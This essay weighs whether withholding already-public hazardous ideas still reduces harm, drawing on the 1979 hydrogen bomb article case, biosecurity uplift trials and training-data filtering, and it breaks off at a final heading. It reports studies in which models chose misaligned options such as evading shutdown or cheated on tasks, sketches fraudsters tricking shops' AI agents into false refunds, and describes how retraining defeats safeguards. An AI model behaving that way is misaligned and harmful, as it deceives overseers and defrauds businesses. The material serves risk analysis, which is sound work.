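# Withholding hazardous AI ideas that already circulate: what difference does it make?

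## The argument that withholding is pointless once an idea is public

In AI research, withholding an idea means keeping all or part of it from the public because its spread could do harm. The person who had the idea usually decides whether to withhold it, and the idea is rarely entirely new. For example, a researcher might notice a way criminals could use current AI models and, before writing it up, search to see whether anyone else has noticed it. The search turns up a blog post containing half of the idea, a conference paper describing a similar method for a harmless purpose, and a forum thread in which somebody guessed the conclusion without working it out. Whether withholding the idea would still make a difference depends on who has read and understood these sources and how soon somebody else will combine them. The researcher seldom knows either, so withholding may look pointless when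 it isn't.

The usual name for this danger, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may do harm or help someone to do it. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information can far outweigh the harm. But he rejected the inference that a public idea is harmless, and described a risk he called an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do damage has countless methods to search through, and a publication that points to an especially potent one shortens the search even if everything in it was already in print.

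### Three kinds of hazardous idea

AI ideas cause harm in different ways, and prior circulation (how widely an idea is already known and how easily people can find and understand it) matters differently for each. The most familiar way is misuse, where someone intends harm and the idea makes it easier. For example, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

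Advances in capability can do harm without any such person. A cheaper way of training models is useful to every developer, and the worry is that it brings powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Bostrom called this kind of danger a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new abilities that can turn out badly regardless of who is competing with whom. His example is the basic physics that laid the ground for the atomic bomb. A researcher who says "they already have it" about such an idea is referring to other laboratories.

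Some ideas may also affect how AI systems behave. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so an essay on how an AI might deceive its makers can end up in a later model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text changes a model's behavior. They trained several versions of a fairly small model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two options, one acceptable and one misaligned, such as evading shutdown or gathering resources against the developers' wishes. The ordinary version picked the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly, about 1 percent of the training text, raised the figure to 51 percent. Adding the same proportion of documents about AIs behaving well lowered it to 9 percent.

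The harmful effect is modest, and it did not appear on questions for which the team had generated no matching documents. After the further training that developers normally apply, the model trained with the bad examples did better than the ordinary one, although bad examples inserted late in training had a more lasting effect. If the harmful effect is real at larger scale, it differs from misuse because a criminal needs to read about a method only once, while a model's behaviour seems to depend on how much text of a given sort it has absorbed. Further essays on a public idea could therefore still add to the effect.

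### Between full publication and silence

Researchers have more options than publishing or keeping quiet. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), which deals with machine-made video, audio and text, divides the choice into what to release, when, and to whom. A researcher can outline a result and keep back the code, or publish code that only an expert could run. A delay can have a fixed length or last until an outside event, such as another group publicising the same technique. An author who chooses that event plans to publish once the technique is already circulating and waiting no longer achieves anything.

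A private warning goes only to those who can act on it. People who find software flaws commonly tell the maker first and the public later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first about the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic (2026) describes. Restricted access lets vetted people use or inspect something that stays closed to everyone else. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) also lists staged release, in which a developer releases a smaller model first and larger ones only if no serious misuse appears, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2.

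*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed as an open research question whether AI researchers should delay some findings for security reasons, or share them only among organisations that meet certain conditions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a detailed procedure with four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and a timed release in which the authors say at once that they are holding something back and why. A committee with at least one independent reviewer and one outside expert would choose the level. It would have to record in writing who might misuse the material, how likely and how large the harm is, what could reduce it, which level applies and when to review the decision. The list does not include how far the material already circulates, though it is hard to see how anyone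 could estimate the expected harm without considering that. Google's statement of its practice, which Ovadya and Whittlestone quote, does include "nature and uniqueness" among the factors that its reviewers consider.

All of these options have drawbacks. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that restriction can concentrate power in a few research groups and can alarm the public by making an advance look more threatening than it is. Bostrom adds that policies of restricting information have often served special interests. A researcher therefore needs a reason to withhold. The argument below is meant to show that no such reason exists once an idea is in circulation.

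### The argument

People have made versions of this argument for years. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, to study the threat, and then released it. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the team justified the release on the grounds that malicious actors could easily build such a model anyway and that knowledge of the attack helps people prepare defences. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the argument that people may already have discussed at length all the important written accounts of how AI might go wrong, so that "the cat is out of the bag". Its author finds this implausible because people can base such accounts on more realistic assumptions as AI gets closer to human-level ability.

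In the full statement below, a misuser is someone who would use the idea to cause harm, and a defender is someone who would use it to prevent harm.

1. Those who would misuse the idea already have it or can easily get it.
2. Those who lack it will soon get it from someone else.
3. Silence deprives defenders of the idea and may draw attention to it.
4. What matters is the difference made by this one decision.

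Therefore the researcher should publish.

If premise 1 is read strictly, premise 2 applies to nobody. The argument makes more sense if premise 1 is about today's capable misusers and premise 2 is about everyone else. Together, these premises imply that publishing does almost no harm, while premise 3 is that withholding has a downside. Premise 4 then allows the researcher to weigh only that harm against that downside and ignore everything else, including what would happen if all researchers reasoned this way.

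The comparison judges an act by its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if one acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a passenger tells a stranger that the stranger's train will leave from another platform. If a loudspeaker announces the change a minute later and the stranger still has time to walk across, the remark makes almost no difference. If the train leaves before the announcement, the stranger can catch it only because of the remark. The remark also matters if the stranger is wearing headphones and would miss the public announcement. The claim that someone "would have found out anyway" is therefore true only if that particular person would have learned the information, and in time to use it.

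### How each premise could be false

Premise 1 fails if the idea is public but the people who would misuse it have not noticed it or could not do anything with it. Premise 2 may still hold, because another researcher may be about to spell the idea out for them. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the path from research to harm into three steps. A misuser has to become aware of a capability, find the skills and resources to use it, and then find it worthwhile. Their example is Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video. Three years after it appeared, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, which they think made harmful use far less likely. They also warn that two pieces of research that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. A researcher faces this risk when they find the parts of an idea online but not the whole.

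Judging premise 1 requires looking at the whole population of wrongdoers, as Shevlane and Dafoe argue, and not only at the most capable misuser, typically a state. They use the term "counterfactual possession" for a misuser or defender getting the knowledge without the publication, and this varies from one group to another. Publication most helps people of middling ability, who can apply an idea but would not have found it. The relevant evidence for premise 1 is therefore signs that misusers are already using or discussing the idea, and trials of how far people of moderate skill get when they start from public sources.

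Even if a few states have the idea, Premise 2 is still false if nobody else will reach it for ten years. Shevlane and Dafoe name three ways a misuser could get the idea: discovering it independently, getting it from other misusers, or reading it in somebody else's paper. They note that many people could rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the research community could have come up with the paper's insight. Counterfactual rarity (how few people have the idea or will soon reach it unaided) can therefore be high for such an insight even though some dangerous people have it.

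The argument depends heavily on the word "soon". Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, set the view that another group will probably release the technology anyway against the reply that a delay can still matter if it gives people time to build defences. A few weeks may be long enough to patch software but too short for slower defences. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), AI agents working for different parties can now find the same software vulnerability independently and cheaply, which removes much of the head start that coordinated disclosure used to give defenders. That makes premise 2 more plausible for software flaws than it was in 2019, and probably for other ideas too as AI takes on more of the research. The direct evidence is the record of how often people independently make the same discovery, and how far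 apart in time.

Premise 3 is in tension with premise 1. If the idea is so easy to find that every capable misuser has it, defenders probably have it too, and silence deprives them of little. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that when the defenders are large technology companies with many AI researchers, they may be the most likely to discover the insight themselves. Defenders may also be unable to use what they learn. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and by the researcher's own account there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. The case for publishing is much better when misusers know the idea, defenders do not, and a cheap fix exists. Even then, a private warning might reach the defenders without informing new misusers, so the argument for publishing must also explain why a warning would not be enough.

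The second half of premise 3, about drawing attention, depends on how the researcher withholds the idea. Bostrom accepts that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. But a researcher who never mentions the idea gives the adversary no such clue, and publishing draws attention too. The risk comes mainly from visible withholding, which includes the public log of restrictions that Navaie wants for accountability. The relevant evidence on premise 3 is how defenders responded to earlier disclosures and how audiences responded to earlier attempts at suppression.

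One can accept all of these factual claims and still reject premise 4, which is about how to decide. Shevlane and Dafoe reject it. They hold that a researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and should set aside two considerations: that another group will soon publish, and that the paper adds only a little to what is already in print. Their reply is persuasive against the first. If ten groups have the same idea and each publishes because it expects the other nine to, the prediction comes true only because they all relied on it. The reply is less persuasive against the second, because no rule that a field adopts today can withdraw what is already published. Still, many small additions can amount to a large one, and Ovadya and Whittlestone list this gradual accumulation among the obstacles to drawing any line at all. They also list defectors, who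 gain by breaking a common agreement. The main empirical question for premise 4 is whether fields have kept such agreements.

Writing about misaligned AI shows that the effect of withholding can depend heavily on whether one author does it or all of them do. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses an experiment at Anthropic in which training on documents about AIs that cheat on their tasks made models cheat more. The larger set of documents ran to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), far more than a small group of authors could publish on any one danger. Alex Turner made a similar point in a disclaimer to *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, writing that self-censorship would be too small to matter among the trillions of other tokens in the training data, and that pessimists about AI should not stop sharing their opinions. Turner advised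 intervening on the training instead. The results of Tice and colleagues fit that advice. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent, but leaving that text in and adding good examples lowered it much more.

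## What it means for an idea to be in circulation

Many ideas are public in one respect and close to secret in another, though under Premise 1 of the argument an idea is either public or not. At least five things can vary separately: who knows the idea, whether the published sources contain all of it or only scattered parts, whether anyone has shown that it works, how much practical skill a user still needs, and whether anyone is paying attention to it.

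### Grading one idea

In an invented case, the researcher who found a blog post, a conference paper and a forum thread has worked out how to get shops' customer service AI agents to pay refunds on false claims. The table shows the idea's grade on each dimension. A high grade means that publishing the idea would change little.

| Dimension | What the search turns up | Circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows it | Some security researchers, and no sign of it on the criminal forums the researcher can see | Low among misusers |
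| Whole or parts | Half is in the blog post and half in the conference paper, and neither mentions the other | Medium |
| Shown to work | Somebody in the forum thread guessed that it would, but nobody has reported trying | Low |
| Skill still needed | An afternoon of ordinary programming | High |
| Attention | The paper is about something harmless, and the thread died after four replies | Low |

The grades shouldn't be averaged, because a misuser who lacks any one of these things may get nowhere. Someone who did this search in a hurry might miss that and wrongly conclude that everything is already online. From a full write-up with a test result, fraudsters would learn about the idea, how to join its two halves and that it works. The high grade for skill makes this worse, since readers would then need little else to use the method. If it took a specialist a year to apply, the same article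 would help far fewer people.

How much a publication adds therefore depends on what is still missing. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle. Publishing one piece is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up by practice and seldom write down. Uplift trials, which compare how far people get with and without a particular source of help, are one way to measure how much the lack of such knowledge holds people back. The paper also notes that information becomes more hazardous if a technique it relies on gets much cheaper. AI models that write working code have similarly lowered the skill needed to carry out ideas about software, so a two-year-old rating of the skill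 an idea requires may be badly out of date.

Proof that a method works can be new information even when the method is already known. A misuser who has heard of ten methods doesn't know which is worth a month's effort, and can learn this from a successful demonstration. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that showing in practice that a weakness could lead to a biological threat may add to the hazard of describing it in theory. But withholding information can also prolong a false alarm. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because they believed no antitoxin existed. Other laboratories later examined the strain and found that an existing antitoxin worked.

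### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 an American court had to decide whether information scattered across open sources counts as public. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with an economics degree and no security clearance, had pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print it and asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details. The department said parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop publication.

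One of the government's theories made prior circulation irrelevant. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or even classified it. It needed to show only that the article contained what the law defined as restricted data about atomic weapons, and that the publisher had the knowledge the law required.

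The government also made a factual argument, which Judge Robert Warren set out alongside the magazine's in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The magazine held that information was public if any diligent seeker could find it. The government accepted that some of Morland's material met this test but denied that this settled the matter. It wanted the court to compare the practical effects of the earlier disclosures and this one, and argued that the danger lay in concepts nobody had yet explained together. The experts' sworn statements, excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, disagreed in the same way. One expert found nothing in the article that did not follow from well-known physical principles. Another called it more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature. Both could have been right, because readers may be able to work something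 out from known principles without having done so.

Warren sided with the government in March and ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed parts. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. Even with the public parts, he thought, somebody had to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and ask the right questions. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few of the millions of people who could see the photograph could have done the calculation.

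Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. He worried that it could save a medium-sized country from exploring "blind alleys". He noted that in the late 1930s a French team had left an elementary point out of its equations for a nuclear chain reaction, and for about a year no other physicist noticed. The magazine said the information was fairly easy to get, but Warren pointed out that only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American explosion. He thought that even if other countries were bound to get it eventually, a delay could still matter a great deal.

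This explains well why scattered information differs from a finished explanation. It is less convincing on how much of the explanation was new, because Warren relied only on written statements from experts who contradicted each other, and he turned down a suggestion to appoint his own panel.

Two of those experts continued the argument in private letters, which Morland published as *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence* (2002). Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, had supported the government. Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory, had supported the magazine. They soon found that they mostly agreed about what each published document contained on its own, but disagreed about who would read the documents together.

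Kidder thought a government that seriously wanted the bomb would hire capable physicists, who would search the literature systematically. He saw no chance that they would miss the relevant articles or fail to draw the conclusion. Bethe was thinking of countries whose scientists might not be quite good enough to find the main idea on their own. He called the earlier spread of the idea among foreign scientists a slow leak, and Morland's article a blow-out.

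Kidder's argument is strong for a government that has already decided to look. Bethe replied that some governments had not decided, and that a route to the hydrogen bomb that looked easy might change their minds about nuclear weapons altogether. Kidder doubted that an article would matter much to such a country compared with the political damage from the test explosions it would need. He also pointed out that the government itself had drawn attention to the article. Its sworn statements had confirmed much of what Morland wrote, and the world had learned from the lawsuit that someone with an undergraduate degree in economics could find the secret. Bethe accepted that this publicity was an incentive even if the article never appeared, but he asked what else a government was supposed to do. Kidder answered that if the government was going to lose, it should have let the article pass without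 comment.

The correspondence ends with a handwritten note in which Bethe told Kidder "you are right" about two of the published documents. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been public for years, but the note supports a narrower reading. Kidder's previous letter had argued that one document directed readers to a more explicit source and that the other contained diagrams that were secret under official rules. Bethe could grant both points and still doubt that anyone in the countries he feared had worked out the secret from what was published.

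In June, Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said that similar material had come out both before and after the court order, and that government lawyers were letting reporters know they wanted to be rid of the case (MPR, 1979). On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day, and its spokesman said the letter had made the issue moot (UPI, *Government drops nuclear secrets suit*, 1979). Knoll said the case had by then cost the magazine $150,000 (The Harvard Crimson, *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the appeal two weeks later, so no higher court decided what "public" means.

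"Moot" meant that a court order could no longer achieve anything. It doesn't follow that the information was already public in March. Hansen's letter is weak evidence that it was, because it dates from August, after months of publicity. A press report from that September, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, said government experts believed their own secret court filings had leaked, so the lawsuit may have helped put the idea into circulation.

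### Harm from repeating what is public

Bethe's fear about governments that had not yet thought of trying is an example of what Bostrom later called an attention hazard. According to Lewis and colleagues, the size of this hazard depends on who the likely misusers are. If they are few and highly sophisticated, researchers can share easy-to-find ideas widely, because those misusers already have them or soon will. But if they are many and unsophisticated, as is clearly the case with refund fraud, publicising even an easy idea is risky, because a large share of them would never have thought of it on their own.

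The same paper gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva agreements between the world wars, Japan's government learned that those powers thought the weapons useful and started its own programme. Lewis and colleagues say al-Qaeda began its programme because of American concern about bioterrorism.

By Ayman al-Zawahiri's account, public warnings about biological and chemical weapons gave al-Qaeda a reason to look into them, although the subject was not secret. Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military chief on 15 April 1999 that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" through repeated public worry about how simple they were to make. He had just read most of a book on the subject and was passing on references to ordinary scientific journals. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter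 later found the message on a computer bought in Kabul, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it.

Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious motive to invent this, so the message is better evidence than a public boast would be, but it is still one man's explanation of how an organisation became interested. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, traced the interest to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Both may have contributed.

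Al-Qaeda also made little progress after it became interested in the weapons. Its programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist in charge could not obtain the material he needed, and the second abandoned his laboratory when the American-led invasion began in 2001. The Belfer Center takes the project more seriously, describing it as sophisticated and intended for mass casualties in the United States, though al-Qaeda never carried out such an attack. The case is good evidence that a warning can prompt someone to search public material, but much weaker evidence that searching is enough to produce a weapon. It also suggests that warnings should leave out claims that weapons are easy to make, since that claim caught Zawahiri's interest and officials could have urged hospitals to prepare without publicizing it.

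### The case that public ideas are no longer hazards

People who discuss catastrophic risks on internet forums have argued about this for years, and some of them think that repeating a public idea does negligible harm. In one debate about biological risks, a contributor argued that an idea stops being a hazard once it is public knowledge. The same contributor thought that a near-copy of public information adds little. For example, if scientists have published the genome of one influenza virus, publishing a similar one hardly changes what a misuser can do. So much dangerous information might already be available that more would hardly make things worse. An idea that an outsider thought of in a day is probably obvious to any expert.

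"Public knowledge" can mean that everyone is talking about an idea or only that a search would find it, and the argument about attention works only for the first meaning. Newspapers regularly report warnings that AI could escape human control, so one more essay repeating the general warning will alert almost nobody. The argument about near-copies is also only partly right, because a second article with the same facts may be clearer, include a test, or reach a hundred times as many readers. Morland's article repeated much that was already in print, and its value to a foreign government would have come largely from how he put the material together.

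Others replied that novelty should be judged by what a fairly uninformed wrongdoer would know, so an idea buried in the scientific literature is still new, and that people are poor judges of whether something obvious to them is obvious to everyone else. They also denied that dangerous information had reached saturation, noting that past weapons programmes struggled to produce anything usable even after obtaining a pathogen. This is a good reply to the claim that things can't get worse, but it also supports the other side. If practical skill is what stops most misusers, one more public fact may do little harm until that skill becomes easier to acquire.

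The view that openness is safe looks strongest when the feared reader is a superintelligent AI. Some people avoid publicly discussing the possibility that a future AI might extort humans by threatening to torture simulated minds, because they fear giving it the idea. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), argues that this caution achieves almost nothing. A superintelligence would have read the whole internet and would be far better than humans at thinking of threats anyway. Threats of torment are also ancient, and criminal gangs and authoritarian governments use them routinely. Most people would shrug off a threat to simulated minds, so an extortionist would do better with an ordinary threat. The post also argues that open discussion could bring more people to work on prevention, which should not be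 left to a small closed group.

A commenter granted that these arguments had merit but objected to how the author had acted on them. A public post with an attention-grabbing title that argues for treating a possible hazard more casually makes a decision for everyone who is more worried. The commenter recommended first talking privately with those people and checking for the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each act alone and the most optimistic of them decides for all. Publishing is easy to do later and hard to undo. Public debate may also lean towards openness, because the most concerned people can't answer in full without discussing the details they want to avoid. The author replied that they had already talked privately with a number of people and had heard no argument that changed their mind.

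The post makes a convincing case that a superintelligence would not need humans to explain threats to it. But less capable AI systems and human extortionists might also come across the idea, and for them it could matter that someone has singled out one kind of threat as especially frightening. An AI can also know about a behaviour without being inclined towards it, and the experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that more text on a familiar theme can shift the inclination a little. It is unknown whether writing about threats would do so. An AI's existing knowledge of an idea is therefore a weaker reason for openness when the worry is how the AI will behave than when it is what the AI can work out.

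## Public information and language models

People who say that an idea is "on the internet anyway" usually mean that someone could find it with a search engine. Bethe and Kidder disagreed about whether anyone would search the literature and put the pieces together. A language model can now do much of that work for anyone who asks and explain the result to a beginner. Some scattered ideas may therefore be much closer to public than they were a few years ago, so writing one up would add less. But models also make new publications easier to use, so a technical paper that only a few hundred specialists could once follow may now help anyone who pastes it into a chatbot.

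The most direct evidence on how much language models add to public sources comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have the internet and a language model with people who have only the internet. Researchers usually run these trials to find out whether a model is dangerous, so their reports focus on the gap between the groups. The internet-only group's results matter just as much to someone deciding whether to publish, because they show how far people get with public information alone. The trials below concern biology and other possible routes to mass-casualty weapons, so they apply only loosely to something like refund fraud, which needs no laboratory.

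### Planning on paper

RAND, an American research institute, ran one of the early trials. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 15 teams of three people to plan a biological attack. Every team had the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots. The teams with chatbots did not produce plans that were significantly more viable than the others' plans. RAND concluded that language models did not increase the risk of such an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be overstated because the teams had only made plans. With so few teams, the trial could also have missed a small or moderate effect.

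RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial at Amazon. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and had 527 participants, most with a little education in the relevant science. One group planned with only a search engine and another with a model Amazon had not yet released. A third group planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it on another. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

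Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for what they called material uplift. The model had to raise scores by at least a tenth of the scoring range, and by more than chance could explain, both for people starting afresh and for people revising. It met this standard in only one of the four fields, which was not biology, even though experts judged its instruction to be expert level in 19 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the field. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer met the standard when the test was repeated.

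A model can fall short of such a strict standard and still help somewhat. Amazon was also testing its own product, and the experts had to guess whether the plans would work, since nobody could carry them out.

### Laboratory work and computer tasks

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of summer 2025. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were switched off. Participants received a list of goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The goals were stand-ins for skills that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Five of the 76 participants with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed the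 core tasks, as did four of the 77 with models (5.2 percent).

The internet-only figure is hard to reconcile with the view that misusers effectively have whatever is public. The five who finished showed that public sources were sufficient, but the other 71 failed even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Outside a trial, they would also have had to set up a laboratory and combine the separate tasks into one project. However, a determined misuser could take longer than eight weeks, and if many people try, a success rate of one novice in fifteen is high.

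The comparison between the groups is much less certain. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have helped a fair amount or slightly hindered.

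Most forecasters had expected both groups to do better. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12 percent would finish with the internet and 27 percent with models. The virologists' median forecasts, 30 and 40 percent, were the least accurate. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 percent. These groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, the results give some support to the view, raised in the forum debate about biological risks, that experts misjudge what outsiders find easy. Researchers who think anyone could already use an idea may be making the same mistake, since they are usually experts in it.

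Models made a much larger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people who were new to complex biological experiments. Ten had no science background, and the other 47 had one and could program. They had up to 13 hours for some problems. Accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and about 17 percent with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. On three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

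The internet-only group's scores stayed largely flat with more time, while the scores of participants with models rose on most tasks. Nine in ten participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill and computer work does not. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. That fits the explanation, because watching someone do a task can teach what text can't. It also means that some of the know-how people call tacit is already public in videos.

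But lack of practice explains only part of the result. More than half of the internet-only group kept a cell culture alive through several rounds, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on the inexperience of would-be attackers.

Wrong advice from the models was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, participants had to work out on a computer which materials to combine, a step that took no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having got this step right. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that the manual work was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had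 requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, and nobody knows how the others would have done with better advice. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

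A third explanation comes from the one set of problems on which Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from models. They gave everyone the key scientific paper for these problems, and the internet-only group scored 58 percent, compared with 53 percent for the group with models. They suggest that participants who had the paper needed to read it rather than search for information. If so, much of the help models give on other problems is in finding the right source, and a publication that gathers an idea in one place would give people without models the same help. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the human participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

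Trials also go out of date quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The 5.2 percent therefore applies to the models of summer 2025, and better advice would probably raise it. The 6.6 percent for the internet alone should stay accurate for longer, but it measures internet use without AI, which is disappearing. Both teams had to keep AI-written summaries out of the control group's search results, whereas most people today already have a model's help in finding and understanding what is online.

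Even a large improvement in skill may raise the danger by a smaller proportion. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with models and 5 percent without them, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. These are only opinions, but they suggest that forecasters see obstacles besides laboratory skill.

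### Asking a model whether an idea is public

A researcher could use language models to test how far an idea already circulates. In the refund fraud example, they might ask several leading models how a dishonest customer could cheat a shop's AI agent, without mentioning the blog post or the conference paper. If the models describe the method right away, any fraudster who thinks to ask can get it too, and premise 1 is stronger than the researcher's own search suggested. If they describe it only after the researcher supplies both halves, the test shows that a model can combine them, but not that a fraudster would have known what to supply.

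This test will tend to make ideas look more available than they are, because the researcher knows what a good answer looks like and which follow-up question to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that their novices often lacked this knowledge. Participants in their study who used the models more did no better on the one task where the effect of heavier use could be checked. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices using them. A model can therefore be capable of giving an answer that most of its users never obtain.

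Language models have the most effect on the dimensions of circulation that depend on effort, because they can collect scattered parts of an idea and lower the skill a reader needs. They do less to bring an idea to people's attention, since someone still has to think of asking about it. A model's untested suggestion also isn't proof that a method works.

### Removing public text from training

Models learn mostly from public text, so developers can try to leave hazardous text out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a fairly small model from scratch and filtered dual-use biology out of the training text for some of them. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a long list, which removed about 8 percent of the documents. Many of these were presumably harmless, because the team preferred to remove too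 much rather than too little. A less strict version used a second program to restore flagged documents that it judged harmless.

The filtered models lost most of the targeted knowledge. They did no better than chance on questions about weapons-relevant biology when the format prevented them from comparing the possible answers. Their general abilities did not measurably suffer. The questions tested factual knowledge, which is easier to measure than the ability to help someone do harm.

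The team then tried to train the removed knowledge back into the filtered models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its internal settings) can continue its training, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the main rival safeguard, which disrupts a finished model's handling of dangerous material.

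Filtering failed to protect against misuse when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, much like the ordinary one. The other safeguard reduced the models' ability to answer from the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

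For someone deciding whether to publish, these results support both choices. Filtering training data lets a developer partly undo publication, at least for what a model knows without searching. An author can't do this once a document is out. But many models can now search the web, and a filtered model can use any clear public write-up it finds. Filtering therefore works best for information that is hard to find, and each new explanation on an open website makes it less effective.

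O'Brien and colleagues qualify this by noting that if a search tool can find the text, a person can too, so the model offers limited extra help. Zhang and colleagues' result when everyone had the key paper fits this view. The argument seems less convincing when applied to the many novices who can find a page but can't understand it.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for hazardous ideas about AI. Dual-use biology has a specialised vocabulary, so a filter can find it with a list of terms. An account of how to cheat a shop's AI agent might use only common words such as "refund" and "receipt", and a filter strict enough to remove it would probably also remove a lot of ordinary business writing.

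### One more document about misbehaving AI

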